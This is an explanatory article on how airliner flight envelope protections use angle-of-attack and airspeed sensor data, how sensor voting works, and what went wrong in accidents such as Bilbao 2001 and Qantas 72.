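# Flight envelope protection systems acting on faulty sensor data

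## What flight envelope protection is and what it measures

Flight envelope protection is control logic in an aircraft's flight computers that limits or overrides the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope. The envelope is the range of speeds, pitch and bank angles, and structural loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, was the first airliner with a full set of such protections. It is fly-by-wire, meaning that the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Every modern fly-by-wire airliner has some form of envelope protection.

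The computers compare the aircraft's limits with an estimate of its state, which they build from a few small sensors on the outside of the fuselage and from instruments inside it that measure acceleration and rotation. The protection can stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft or flying it too fast when this estimate is right. If it is wrong, the same logic can push a healthy aircraft's nose down, or do nothing while the aircraft stalls.

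### Lift, angle of attack and stall

A wing produces lift by deflecting air downwards. The amount of lift L is

L = ½ρV²S · C(α)

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. C depends mainly on α, the angle of attack: the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. As α grows, C rises almost in a straight line up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, lift falls away, and the wing has stalled. The cure is to lower the nose until the air flows smoothly again, so a protection that responds to a supposed stall also lowers the nose.

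Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle of the aircraft's body to the horizon. With the wings level and the air still, pitch is roughly the angle of the flight path plus the angle of attack. An aircraft climbing at 2° with its nose 5° up has an angle of attack of about 3°. If it is sinking at 15° with its nose still 5° up, the angle of attack is about 20°, although the view of the horizon is the same. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on the accident to Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, gives the normal range for that type as 1 to 10°, and 2 to 3° in cruise. Like most airliners, the A330 did not display angle of attack to its pilots.

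Pilots do have airspeed in front of them, and it is a useful guide, but it does not show by itself how close a stall is. Put the maximum value of C into the equation, set lift equal to the weight W times the load factor n (the number of times its own weight that the wing is carrying), and the stalling speed comes out as

V = √(2nW / ρS·C_max)

An airspeed indicator measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which depends on air density (ρ) and speed (V) but not on weight (W), load factor (n) or maximum lift coefficient (C_max), all of which affect the stall speed. A heavy aircraft stalls at a higher speed than a light one. In a level turn with 60° of bank, the wing carries twice the aircraft's weight, so an aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in straight flight stalls at about 170 in the turn. The critical angle of attack does not change with weight or load factor, which makes it the better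 quantity for a protection to use, although flaps, ice on the wing and speeds approaching that of sound all shift it.

Overspeed is the opposite limit. Air loads grow with the square of the speed, and close to the speed of sound, shock waves form on the wing, which shake the aircraft and can change how it responds to the controls. The A330's maximum operating speed was 330 knots, with a separate limit at high altitude set as a fraction of the speed of sound. Overspeed protection therefore depends on measured airspeed, while stall protection depends mostly on angle of attack.

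### From the vane to the flight computer

The angle-of-attack sensor is a vane, a small pivoting fin on the side of the nose that lines up with the passing air. The A330 has three. Each can swing through 65° either way and has two independent electrical outputs, which go to an air data unit, the computer that turns raw signals into flight data. On Airbus types, the air data unit is one half of a combined box, the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), whose other half works out the aircraft's attitude and motion. The air data unit compares the vane's two outputs and, if they agree, corrects for a fixed offset of 25° and for the position of the slats and flaps. It sends out a new value 16 times a second. The comparison can catch a fault in one of the two outputs, but not a vane that has frozen in place, because both outputs then give the same wrong angle.

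Aircraft determine airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, which is a forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of air brought to rest inside it. Static ports, flush with the skin of the fuselage, measure the pressure of the surrounding air. Air data modules convert both pressures into digital signals, and the air data unit calculates airspeed from the difference between them. Altitude is calculated from the static pressure alone.

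Each of the A330's three units has its own vane, pitot probe and pair of static ports, but there are only two temperature probes, so one of them serves two units. All three units send data to each of three primary flight control computers. One of these computers acts as master and calculates the orders for the control surfaces.

The ATSB notes that nearly every one of the unit's air data values is measured independently of the one before, so a corrupted value has no lasting effect on the calculation. The unit's inertial part adds each small movement to a running total, so an error there carries forward.

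### How the readings go wrong

Ice can lock a vane in place, so that its reading stops changing but still looks plausible. A bird or ground equipment can bend a vane or break it off, which tends to cause a sudden jump in the reading. A miscalibrated vane moves normally but reads a fixed number of degrees too high or too low, and this error can already be present when the aircraft leaves the gate.

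A blocked pitot probe can make the indicated airspeed too low or too high. If ice closes the front opening while the drain hole stays clear, the pressure inside leaks away and the indicated speed drops towards zero. If the drain hole closes too, the pressure stays trapped in the probe. As the aircraft climbs and the outside pressure falls, the difference between the two pressures grows and the indicated speed rises, even if the aircraft is slowing down. Blocked static ports freeze the altitude reading and make the airspeed read too low in a climb and too high in a descent.

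Sensors can also work correctly while the electronics that process their signals output wrong values, as happened on Qantas Flight 72. Faulty data may appear as a brief spike, a lasting step or a steady drift from the true value.

An air data unit can label each value it sends as valid or invalid, and the flight control computers ignore values labelled invalid. The A330's designers relied on this self-detection as the main defence against equipment faults. If a unit labels a wrong value as valid, the receiving computer has to catch the error, usually by comparing the value with those from the other units.

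### Warnings, limits and commands

The effect of a bad sensor value depends on what the computers are allowed to do with it. On Airbus aircraft this varies with the control law, the set of rules by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law includes all the protections, which cover angle of attack, load factor, pitch, bank and high speed. After certain failures the system drops to alternate law, which on the A330 has no high angle-of-attack protection and provides some of the other protections by different logic. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's controls and there are no protections.

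A warning only informs the crew. The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket sound. In normal law, it has a high threshold of 23° to prevent unnecessary alerts. A false warning distracts the crew and may lead them to make a wrong decision, but they keep control of the aircraft.

A limit on commands stops the aircraft from responding to the pilot's input beyond a certain point, for example when the pilot keeps pulling back. A false limit caused by faulty sensor data takes away some of the pilot's control, perhaps the part needed to climb over a hill, but it has no effect unless the pilot commands more than it allows.

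Some systems also move the controls without any command from the pilots. On the A330, if the angle of attack exceeds a set threshold in normal law, the master computer orders the elevators to push the nose down. This happened twice on Qantas 72 in level cruise, and the ATSB found that the pilots' sticks had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds the first time and 2.8 seconds the second. MCAS, which was involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, also moved a control surface without crew input. This kind of intervention does the most harm when the data are wrong, but it is also the most useful kind when they are right, because it works even if the pilots have frozen or misread the situation.

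### What a wrong estimate can lead to

A false activation occurs when the angle of attack used by the computers is above the limit while the true angle is safely below it, so the protection acts on an aircraft that is within its limits. A missed activation occurs when the true angle is at or above the limit but the value the computers are using is below it. The aircraft can then stall even though its protection is nominally working. Frozen angle-of-attack vanes caused a missed activation on XL Airways 888T in 2008 and a false one on Lufthansa 1829 in 2014.

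The remaining outcome is withdrawal, in which the computers detect that their data is faulty and switch the protection off, as they did on Air France 447 in 2009. This design choice is often sensible, because a protection that acts on data known to be bad is worse than none. But the crew loses the protection when their own instruments may also be unreliable.

The size of the error in a sensor reading can determine whether the protection activates falsely or switches off. The A330's system left normal law, switching the protection off, if the angle of attack it was using fell outside a range of −10° to +30°. A value of 26°, roughly what the computers were using on Qantas 72 while the aircraft flew at a little over 2°, falls inside that range and triggers a dive. Narrowing the range would switch the protection off in some cases where it would otherwise activate falsely, but also in some real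 emergencies when the angle of attack is extreme.

### How likely a failure may be

Regulators accept that equipment fails, but they require failures with worse effects to be rarer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets out the current scale, which has four classes for failures that affect safety and one for those that do not.

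| Class | Effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
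| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The A330 went through certification in the early 1990s under older European rules with the same four class names and much the same probabilities.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authorities who were certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and split the budget equally among them, which allowed each failure a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

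Flight experience can refute a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour but can hardly establish it. The A330 and A340 had flown about 28 million hours when the ATSB reported, and a failure at exactly that rate would be expected only 0.03 times in that period. Manufacturers therefore have to support the claim by analysis, usually by multiplying small probabilities. Suppose one angle-of-attack channel gives a badly wrong value once in 100,000 hours. If two such channels fail independently, the probability that both do so in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if one in a hundred of each channel's failures has a cause that affects both channels, the joint probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

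Partly for this reason, the rules supplement probability calculations with a requirement that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, so three vanes that freeze for the same reason count as one failure. The guidance lists sensors that supply several systems among the shared causes of failure to look for.

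Assigning a failure to a severity class takes judgment, much of it about pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. Manufacturers may assume that the crew responds correctly if the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response does not overload the crew. Optimistic assumptions about pilots can therefore move a failure from catastrophic to hazardous, or from hazardous to major, and each step allows it to happen a hundred times as often. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and expected pilot response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

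A stall protection that has silently failed does no harm until the aircraft approaches a stall, so the analysis of missed activation combines the probability of the failure with the probability of approaching a stall. If aircraft came near a stall once in 100,000 hours, a protection that was out of action one time in 10,000 would just meet the 10⁻⁹ target, again assuming the two are independent. The weak point of this analysis is how long the fault goes unnoticed. Engineers call a fault that nobody detects when it occurs, such as a frozen vane in steady cruise, a latent failure. The FAA conceded in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that accompanies the guidance, that its existing regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure plus one other failure could be catastrophic. The new rule, in force since September 2024, requires manufacturers applying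 for certification to limit that risk. The aircraft in all the accidents named here were certified before it.

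## How a protection turns a measurement into a control command

Airbus's stall protection is a well-documented example of how an angle-of-attack reading becomes an elevator movement. The details vary with aircraft type and software, and the figures below are for the A320 family in normal law.

### Alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max

In ordinary flight the sidestick commands a load factor. With the stick at neutral, the computers hold about 1 g and adjust the tailplane automatically, so the pilot does not have to trim. If the aircraft is flying level with the engines at idle and the automatic throttle off, it slows down and the wing loses lift. The computers raise the nose to make up for the loss, so the angle of attack gradually increases even though the pilot has not moved the stick.

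The first threshold is alpha prot. Code7700, a website for pilots that quotes Airbus's training manual, describes how the automatic trim stops at this angle. The stick also changes its meaning. The French accident investigation bureau explains the change in BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014): the stick now commands an angle of attack, in proportion to how far the pilot moves it. Neutral holds roughly alpha prot, and full back stick gives alpha max, which the aircraft will not exceed however long the pilot pulls. In between, the commanded angle is

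α_commanded = α_prot + s(α_max − α_prot)

where s runs from 0 at neutral to 1 at full back stick. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft stays near alpha prot and, without enough thrust, descends.

When the angle of attack reaches the alpha floor threshold, the computers command full go-around thrust from the engines, whatever the position of the thrust levers. The Spanish accident commission's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (CIAIAC, 2006) gives a set of A320 thresholds for the software that the accident aircraft carried in 2001.

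| Flap setting | Alpha prot | Alpha floor | Alpha max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flap 3 | 14.5° | 14° | 17.5° |
| Full flap | 12° | 13° | 15° |

With full flap, pulling the stick halfway back commands an angle of attack of 13.5°. At flap 3, the extra thrust comes on slightly before the stick starts to command angle of attack.

The autopilot disconnects one degree past alpha prot, and the tailplane can no longer trim further nose-up. The protection also latches, staying active as long as the pilot keeps pulling. According to the BEA, the pilot has to push the stick past half its forward travel to leave it, or push for at least a second once the angle of attack is below alpha max. Below alpha prot, holding the stick at neutral for half a second is enough.

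The commanded angle of attack depends on changes in airspeed as well as on the stick. An aircraft at a high angle of attack tends to swing slowly between diving and climbing, gaining speed as it descends and losing it as it climbs, a motion called a phugoid. The A320's computers damp this motion by lowering the nose when airspeed is falling, even if this takes the angle of attack below the one the pilot is asking for.

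### Why the limits fall as Mach number rises

Mach number is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Air accelerates as it passes over the wing, so shock waves form there before the aircraft reaches the speed of sound. The airflow can break away from the wing behind a strong shock wave, causing a shaking called buffet. Raising the angle of attack accelerates the air further, so buffet begins at a smaller angle when the Mach number is higher.

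Test crews measure the angle-of-attack limit in flight. As Airbus explains in *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023), they fly in direct law, which has no protections, at a series of Mach numbers and increase the angle of attack until the buffet is strong enough to deter them from increasing it further. They then switch to normal law and adjust the protection so that full back stick raises the angle only to where mild buffet begins, far short of that point. At low speed, they base the limit on the measured stall angle instead. As a result, full back stick at low altitude gives nearly all the lift the wing can produce, while in cruise it gives a sharp manoeuvre with some shaking.

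The lower limit in cruise leaves less room for sensor error. If the threshold is 12° on approach and the aircraft flies at 7°, a false activation takes an error of 5°. If the threshold is 5° in cruise (a made-up figure) and the aircraft flies at 2.5°, an error of 2.5° is enough. The threshold also depends on a second measurement, Mach number, which the computers calculate from the pitot and static pressures.

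### The general rule, and what a biased sensor does to it

Without the details, a protection of this kind comes down to two lines. Let u be the nose-up command that reaches the elevator, u_pilot the command from the stick, and α̂ the computers' estimate of the angle of attack:

u = u_pilot, if α̂ ≤ α_limit

u = −min(k(α̂ − α_limit), u_max), if α̂ > α_limit

The constant k sets how strongly the protection reacts to each degree of excess, and u_max is its authority, the largest nose-down command it can give. MCAS on the 737 MAX roughly fits this form, as do the mathematical safety filters that engineers put on robots.

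Real designs blend the two lines. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, built one for a simulated F-16 fighter. It fades out the pilot's command before the limit, adds a nose-down command that grows as the angle approaches it, and damps the result according to how fast the nose is already moving. They also convert the structural load limit into an angle of attack:

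α_load = W·n_max / (q·S·C_α)

Here W is the weight, n_max the highest permitted load factor, S the wing area, C_α the increase in lift coefficient per unit of angle of attack, and q the dynamic pressure, ½ρV². The protection uses the lower of the stall limit and this load limit. If the measured airspeed is 10% too low, q is 19% too low and the load limit about 23% too high, so the pilot can overstress the aircraft even though the protection is working as designed.

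The effect of an angle-of-attack error is simpler still. If the sensor reads b degrees too high, then α̂ = α + b, and the condition α̂ > α_limit becomes

α > α_limit − b

The real limit moves by exactly the size of the error, in the opposite direction. With the A320's full-flap thresholds, this gives:

| Sensor error | True angle at which the protection engages | True angle at full back stick |
|---|---|---|
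| Reads 4° too high | 8° | 11° |
| Correct | 12° | 15° |
| Reads 4° too low | 16° | 19° |

In the first case, the aircraft is safe from stalling but loses some of its ability to pull up, and the protection may engage during an ordinary approach. In the last case, if the wing stalls at 17°, the protection engages just before the stall but still lets the pilot raise the angle of attack past it.

Feedback still works when the error is constant. As the nose goes down, the reading falls with it, and the aircraft settles at an angle of attack that is wrong by b. A frozen vane removes this feedback. If it has stuck above the limit, lowering the nose does not change the reading, and the protection keeps pushing the nose down until someone disables it or the aircraft crashes. How far the protection can move the elevator depends on u_max, and other functions, such as the anti pitch-up compensation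 on the A330, can add to that movement.

### Hard limits, soft limits and the stick pusher

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal law, the pilot cannot use the stick to take the aircraft past alpha max, 67° of bank or, with flaps up, a load factor of 2.5.

Boeing chose soft limits for the 777 and kept them on the 787. Both aircraft are fly-by-wire but have a conventional control column and wheel, which motors make harder to move as the aircraft nears a limit. Close to the stall, the pilot has to pull harder and harder to raise the nose further. In a steep bank, the wheel pushes back towards level. Pilots can feel from the resistance that they are leaving the normal envelope, but they can still exceed the limit by using more force.

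The stick pusher, an older device, pushes the control column forward at a set angle of attack. Manufacturers fit it mainly to aircraft with a dangerous natural stall, including some with a tailplane on top of the fin, where the wake of the stalled wing can make the tailplane much less effective. Like a hard protection, the pusher acts without a command from the pilots, but they feel the column move and can hold it back or disconnect the device.

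Airbus's case for hard limits starts with accidents in which crews stalled despite repeated stall warnings. Airbus's *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes a protection robust enough for the pilot to "stand on" it. A crew that sees a hillside or another aircraft ahead can immediately pull the stick fully back and get the most lift the wing can give, without having to judge how close it is to stalling. A soft limit gives less help to a pilot who has misunderstood the situation. In 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo pulled back when the stall warning came on and kept pulling against the stick pusher. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

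Boeing holds that the pilot should have final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. Its defenders often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered with a pull-up of around 5 g, twice the limit that an Airbus would have imposed, and landed the damaged aircraft. Airbus has replied that an A320 would never have entered that dive, because its protections would have stopped the roll. Supporters of soft limits can answer that this assumes the protections are available and receiving correct data.

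Airbus gives its crews a related caution: they may use full back stick without hesitation in normal law, but if a stall warning sounds they must start the stall recovery immediately, because the aircraft may have dropped into a law with no protection. Pilots who have learned to pull back and rely on the protection therefore need to notice when it is lost.

Much of the disagreement over hard and soft limits is about whether the pilot or the computers are more likely to be wrong near the edge of the envelope. A hard limit saves the aircraft from a pilot's mistake, which a soft limit might not. But if the sensors are wrong, the pilot can overpower a soft limit with some effort, while a hard limit stays until the crew can switch the protection off. Far more people have died because pilots lost control of sound aircraft than because protections activated falsely. This favours hard limits, though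 less so if the state estimate has a single point of failure.

### What protection achieves when the sensors are right

On 20 July 2012 an Air France A321, registered F-GTAN, was approaching Paris with its autopilot on, its automatic throttle off and its engines at idle. The crew had levelled off at 4,000 feet, and both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft the controller had mentioned. For about 30 seconds the autopilot held the altitude by raising the nose while the speed fell. The autopilot disconnected at 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew should have selected.

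The captain added thrust but also pulled back for more than ten seconds, because he was intent on keeping his altitude. On an unprotected aircraft that pull could have led to a stall. The protection limited the angle of attack, the speed fell no lower than 172 knots, and the aircraft lost about 160 feet before it climbed. The BEA found that the captain never realised the protection was active. He exited it by accident when he pushed forward to counter the nose-up effect of the engines. The protection has no sound alert of its own, and the flight director, the bars on the display that show pilots where to steer, indicated more nose-up. The BEA recommended better training in recognising the protection.

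US Airways flight 1549 is a more mixed case. The A320 landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after birds disabled both engines, and all 155 people on board survived. The protection kept the slow aircraft from stalling close to the water without thrust, but it also reduced the captain's control in the last few seconds. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* puts the touchdown at about 125 knots and 13° angle of attack, and describes the protection as inhibiting the flare, the raising of the nose that slows the descent just before landing. A performance study quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a post on a pilots' forum, traces this to the phugoid damping, which weakened the nose-up response as the captain kept pulling further back below 100 feet. The aircraft was still descending at 750 feet per minute when it hit the river.

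In its accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots would understand the aircraft better if their training covered how the protection can weaken their stick inputs. It recommended that Airbus operators add this to their ground courses.

Single flights cannot show how many accidents protections prevent. The figures usually cited come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations. The fourth consists of fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection, and its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third generation's. Airbus sells aircraft with these protections, and its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so its definitions are worth checking.

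The count excludes test and acceptance flights, so it omits XL Airways 888T, an acceptance flight on which an A320 stalled with frozen vanes. Accidents due mainly to a system failure go into another category, so a crash caused by a protection acting on bad data may not count as loss of control. The 737 MAX belongs to the third generation. The fourth includes the 777 and 787 as well as the Airbus types, so comparing the generations cannot settle the argument over hard and soft limits.

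Much else changed between the third and fourth generations, and Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture. Runway excursions give a rough idea of how much such general progress contributed, since stall protection does little to prevent them. Their fatal accident rate fell by 60%. If general progress explained all of that fall and reduced loss-of-control accidents equally, it would have left 40% of the earlier loss-of-control rate. Only 9% remained, so something else must have cut the rate by nearly 80% more. This estimate is crude because runway excursions have had technical fixes of their own.

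The last ten years are a fairer comparison because both generations were flying under the same modern rules. In that decade, the third generation had about 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and the fourth had none. At the third generation's rate, the fourth generation's 21 million flights in 2025 alone would have produced about one such accident. Differences between airlines and routes may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, and protection is the most plausible cause of the rest.

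### Bilbao 2001: harm with correct sensors

In the Bilbao accident, the protection activated falsely even though the angle-of-attack vanes worked. On the night of 7 February 2001 an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was landing in gusty wind. In the last 200 feet it flew through an updraft, a downdraft and another updraft. Both pilots pulled back to flare, but the nose did not come up. The aircraft hit the runway descending at 1,200 feet per minute, with a peak load of 4.75 g, and the nose gear collapsed. One passenger was seriously injured, and the airline wrote the aircraft off.

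The true angle of attack never exceeded 10°, and alpha prot with full flap was 12°. The protection engaged because this version of the software compared the threshold with a prediction:

α_anticipated = α + f · dα/dt

The factor f was 0 for nose-up stick inputs up to 5°, rose to 1 at 10°, and stayed at 1 above that. The A320 adds the two pilots' inputs together. Both were pulling back, so the sum soon passed 10° and the prediction was applied in full. The gusts were raising the angle of attack by 3 or 4° per second on average. With f at 1, an angle of 9° rising at 4° per second gives an anticipated angle of 13°, enough to trigger the protection.

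The pilots kept pulling back, so the protection stayed on. A growing tailwind then reduced the airspeed. The computers may have treated this as the start of a phugoid and lowered the nose just before impact. Alpha floor could not help because it does not operate below 100 feet on landing.

Airbus fed the recorded stick movements and the reconstructed winds into a simulator, and the simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had. The same inputs did not reproduce the accident with older software that lacked the prediction term. The CIAIAC concluded that the protection had caused the accident under a combination of gusts and double stick inputs that the designers had not considered.

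The designers had added the prediction to catch a stall earlier when a pilot manoeuvres violently. This was reasonable at altitude but a bad idea a few metres above a runway, where the aircraft needs to raise its nose and a gust can look like the start of a stall. Airbus removed the prediction from the A320's software and made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet. Until the new version was ready, crews had to land with flap 3 and at least 10 knots of extra speed in gusty conditions. The French authorities made the change mandatory across the A320 family by the end of 2002.

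## How flight computers choose between disagreeing sensors

Airliners carry two or three of each important sensor, and the readings never match exactly. Air flows slightly differently past each side of the nose, and a gust can reach one vane a moment before another. The flight computers use a process called voting to combine several angle of attack readings into one before a protection compares it with a limit. They also use voting to decide when a disagreement is large enough, and has lasted long enough, to mean that a sensor has failed.

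### Medians, averages and time limits

Flight computers with three sensors usually take the median, or middle value, of the readings. Suppose the true angle of attack is 2.3° and the readings are 2.3°, 2.3° and 50.6°. The median is 2.3°, and it would still be 2.3° if the faulty sensor read 500°. As long as two sensors are right, the median cannot fall outside the range of their readings. If two are wrong in the same direction, the median is one of the wrong values and the working sensor looks like the faulty one.

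An average uses every reading, so it smooths out small random differences and can cancel errors in opposite directions. But part of a large error remains in the result. The average of the three readings above is 18.4°, more than the A320's alpha max with flap 3 or full flap.

Rate limiting restricts how fast the value in use can change:

|α̂_new − α̂_old| ≤ r·Δt

Here r is the highest permitted rate of change and Δt is the time between samples. If r is 10° per second (a made-up figure) and the computers take a sample every 40 milliseconds, the value can move by only 0.4° per sample, so a single wild reading has almost no effect. If the error persists, the value in use gradually moves towards the wrong reading. Once the readings are correct again, the limiter also slows the return to the right value.

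The computers typically stop using a sensor altogether when its reading has differed from the median by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. The delay is needed because gusts and sharp manoeuvres make healthy sensors disagree briefly. If it is too short, the computers reject good sensors, and if it is too long, they may act on bad ones. Each rejection also leaves fewer sensors to compare. With only two left, the computers can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong, so the safest response is often to switch off the function that relies on them, as Boeing later arranged for MCAS on the 737 MAX.

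Most systems combine several of these methods. The A330 and A340 used all of them for angle of attack, and the flaw that led to injuries on Qantas 72 was in how the methods were combined.

### The A330's algorithm for angle of attack

For most flight data, the A330's computers took the median of the sensor readings. Angle of attack was an exception because vane 1 is on the left of the nose, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. In sideslip, when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two sides can give different readings. The median would then come from vane 2 or 3, even if vane 1 were the most accurate.

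The designers therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side. In the simplest case, sideslip makes one side read too high by some amount e and the other too low by the same amount, and the average removes the error:

½[(α + e) + (α − e)] = α

Vane 3 served as a check on the other two and as a spare. The ATSB sets out the procedure in its final report, and in slightly simplified form it ran as follows:

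1. Every 40 milliseconds, each computer compared the three angle-of-attack values with their median. If one differed from it by more than a threshold for more than 1 second, the computer rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight. The pilots received no message about the rejection.
2. In normal operation, the computer used the average of vanes 1 and 2, with a rate limit.
3. If vane 1 or vane 2 differed from the median by more than a threshold, the computer stored the last valid value of its input and used it for 1.2 seconds. During that time it ignored the current readings of both vanes when calculating its orders.
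4. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it took the current average of vanes 1 and 2 for one sample. It applied no rate limit to this sample and did not compare it with the median, although the 1-second check in step 1 was still running.
5. It then returned to step 2.

This worked for the faults the designers considered. If vane 1 jumped to a wrong value and stayed there, the computer held the old value and rejected unit 1 after 1 second. It ended the hold 0.2 seconds later and used the average of vanes 2 and 3. Both are on the right, so their average no longer cancelled sideslip, but it was free of the fault. A slowly drifting vane had a small effect until it crossed the threshold, when the computer treated it the same way. A single short spike was over before the hold ended, and further spikes during the hold had no effect.

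In all these cases the unchecked sample in step 4 was harmless, because by then the fault had either gone away or lasted long enough for the computer to reject the unit. The exception was a fault that went away within a second and was back when the hold ended.

### The two spikes on Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, the Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. At 04:40:26 UTC, air data inertial reference unit 1 began sending brief wrong values for all its flight data. The unit labelled its faulty inertial data invalid but sent the faulty air data as valid. The autopilot soon disconnected, and the pilots received a stream of warnings, most of them false. The other two units worked normally throughout.

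For two minutes the algorithm stopped the spikes from affecting the elevators, but at 04:42:27 the aircraft pitched down. The flight recorder had not stored the value the computers were using, so Airbus reconstructed it by feeding patterns of spikes into its engineering simulator until the simulated elevators moved as the real ones had. The pattern that matched was a pair of spikes in the data from unit 1, with the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began. The recorded spikes were 50.625°, and the true angle was about 2.3°.

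| Time from start of first spike | Unit 1 value | Unit 2 value | Angle the computers used | Stage of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Normal averaging |
| 0 s | 50.625° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Hold begins; the 1-second check also begins |
| Before 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° | Spike ends too early for rejection; hold continues |
| 1.2 s | 50.625° | 2.3° | 26.5° | Hold ends; computers accept one unchecked sample |
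| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.625° | 2.3° | 26.5° | Normal averaging, with the second spike still present |
| After about 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26.5° | Rate limit slows the return |

The jump at 1.2 seconds is the average of a correct value and a wild one:

(50.625° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26.5°

The ATSB rounds this average to 26°. The unrounded value was about 3.5° below the 30° limit, above which the protection would have switched off. With unit 2 reading 2.3°, the average would have exceeded the limit only if the spike had been above 57.7°.

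A median would have prevented this pitch-down, because units 2 and 3 both had the right value. The designers avoided using one because it would not have handled two vanes on the same side being wrong together.

### How two corrections added up

Two functions responded to the false angle of attack of 26.5°. The high angle-of-attack protection could move the elevators about 4° nose-down under the conditions of the flight, and anti pitch-up compensation could add as much as 6° more.

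The compensation applies nose-down elevator to counter the pitch-up that swept-wing aircraft can experience at a high Mach number and a high angle of attack. Normally, the centre of lift is behind the centre of gravity, so extra lift tends to push the nose back down. The tips of a swept wing are its rearmost part, and if they stall first, the centre of lift moves forward and this effect weakens. The aircraft may then pitch up further into the stall. The compensation operates only above Mach 0.65 with the landing gear and flaps retracted, so it was available in the cruise.

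Airbus had designed the computers to add the two movements if the same reading triggered both. The total was 10° of elevator, which matches the flight recorder data. The compensation also works in alternate law, so a spike above the 30° limit would probably have removed only the 4° that came from the protection.

In the simulation, a second spike that lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended was enough to trigger a nose-down order. The order lasted about 1.8 seconds, more than four times as long as the spike. The rate limit was meant to keep brief errors from affecting the aircraft, but it prolonged the order by slowing the fall of the value in use back to the triggering threshold.

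The ATSB's first interim report put the maximum nose-down pitch at about 8.4° and the height loss at 650 feet. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 needed hospital treatment.

The computers detected a fault but did not identify it. Each one has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which repeats the calculation. The two channels read the sensors at slightly different times, so they came out of the hold at different moments and calculated different elevator positions. Computer 1 therefore gave up control of the elevators. Computer 3 took over as master but failed a similar check, and computer 2 replaced it.

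Switching computers could not help because all three ran the same algorithm on the same data. At 04:45:08, with computer 2 as master, the aircraft pitched down again. The simulation needed at least four spikes and two holds to reproduce this event. Computer 2 then also failed its check. After another fault in computer 3, computer 1 became master again but could no longer operate as master in normal law. The system dropped to alternate law, leaving only the compensation, and the elevators reached 5.4° nose-down. According to the interim report, the aircraft pitched to 3.5° below the horizon and lost about 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

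### A repair that introduced a new fault

Airbus originally planned to give the A330 and A340 the A320's angle-of-attack algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. The design passed Airbus's reviews and its preliminary safety assessment. Then, on an A340 test flight in December 1991, vanes 2 and 3 briefly gave wrong readings while vane 1 was correct, and the computers rejected vane 1 because it disagreed with the majority.

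Airbus added the hold, among other changes, to fix this problem. Its engineers judged that 1.2 seconds was the longest the aircraft could safely fly on an old angle of attack during a vigorous manoeuvre, so they made the computers take a current value after each hold before another could begin. The computers did not check this sample. The algorithm therefore kept them from relying on an old value for too long when the aircraft was really pitching up fast, but it did not protect them from a faulty sensor when they took the new value.

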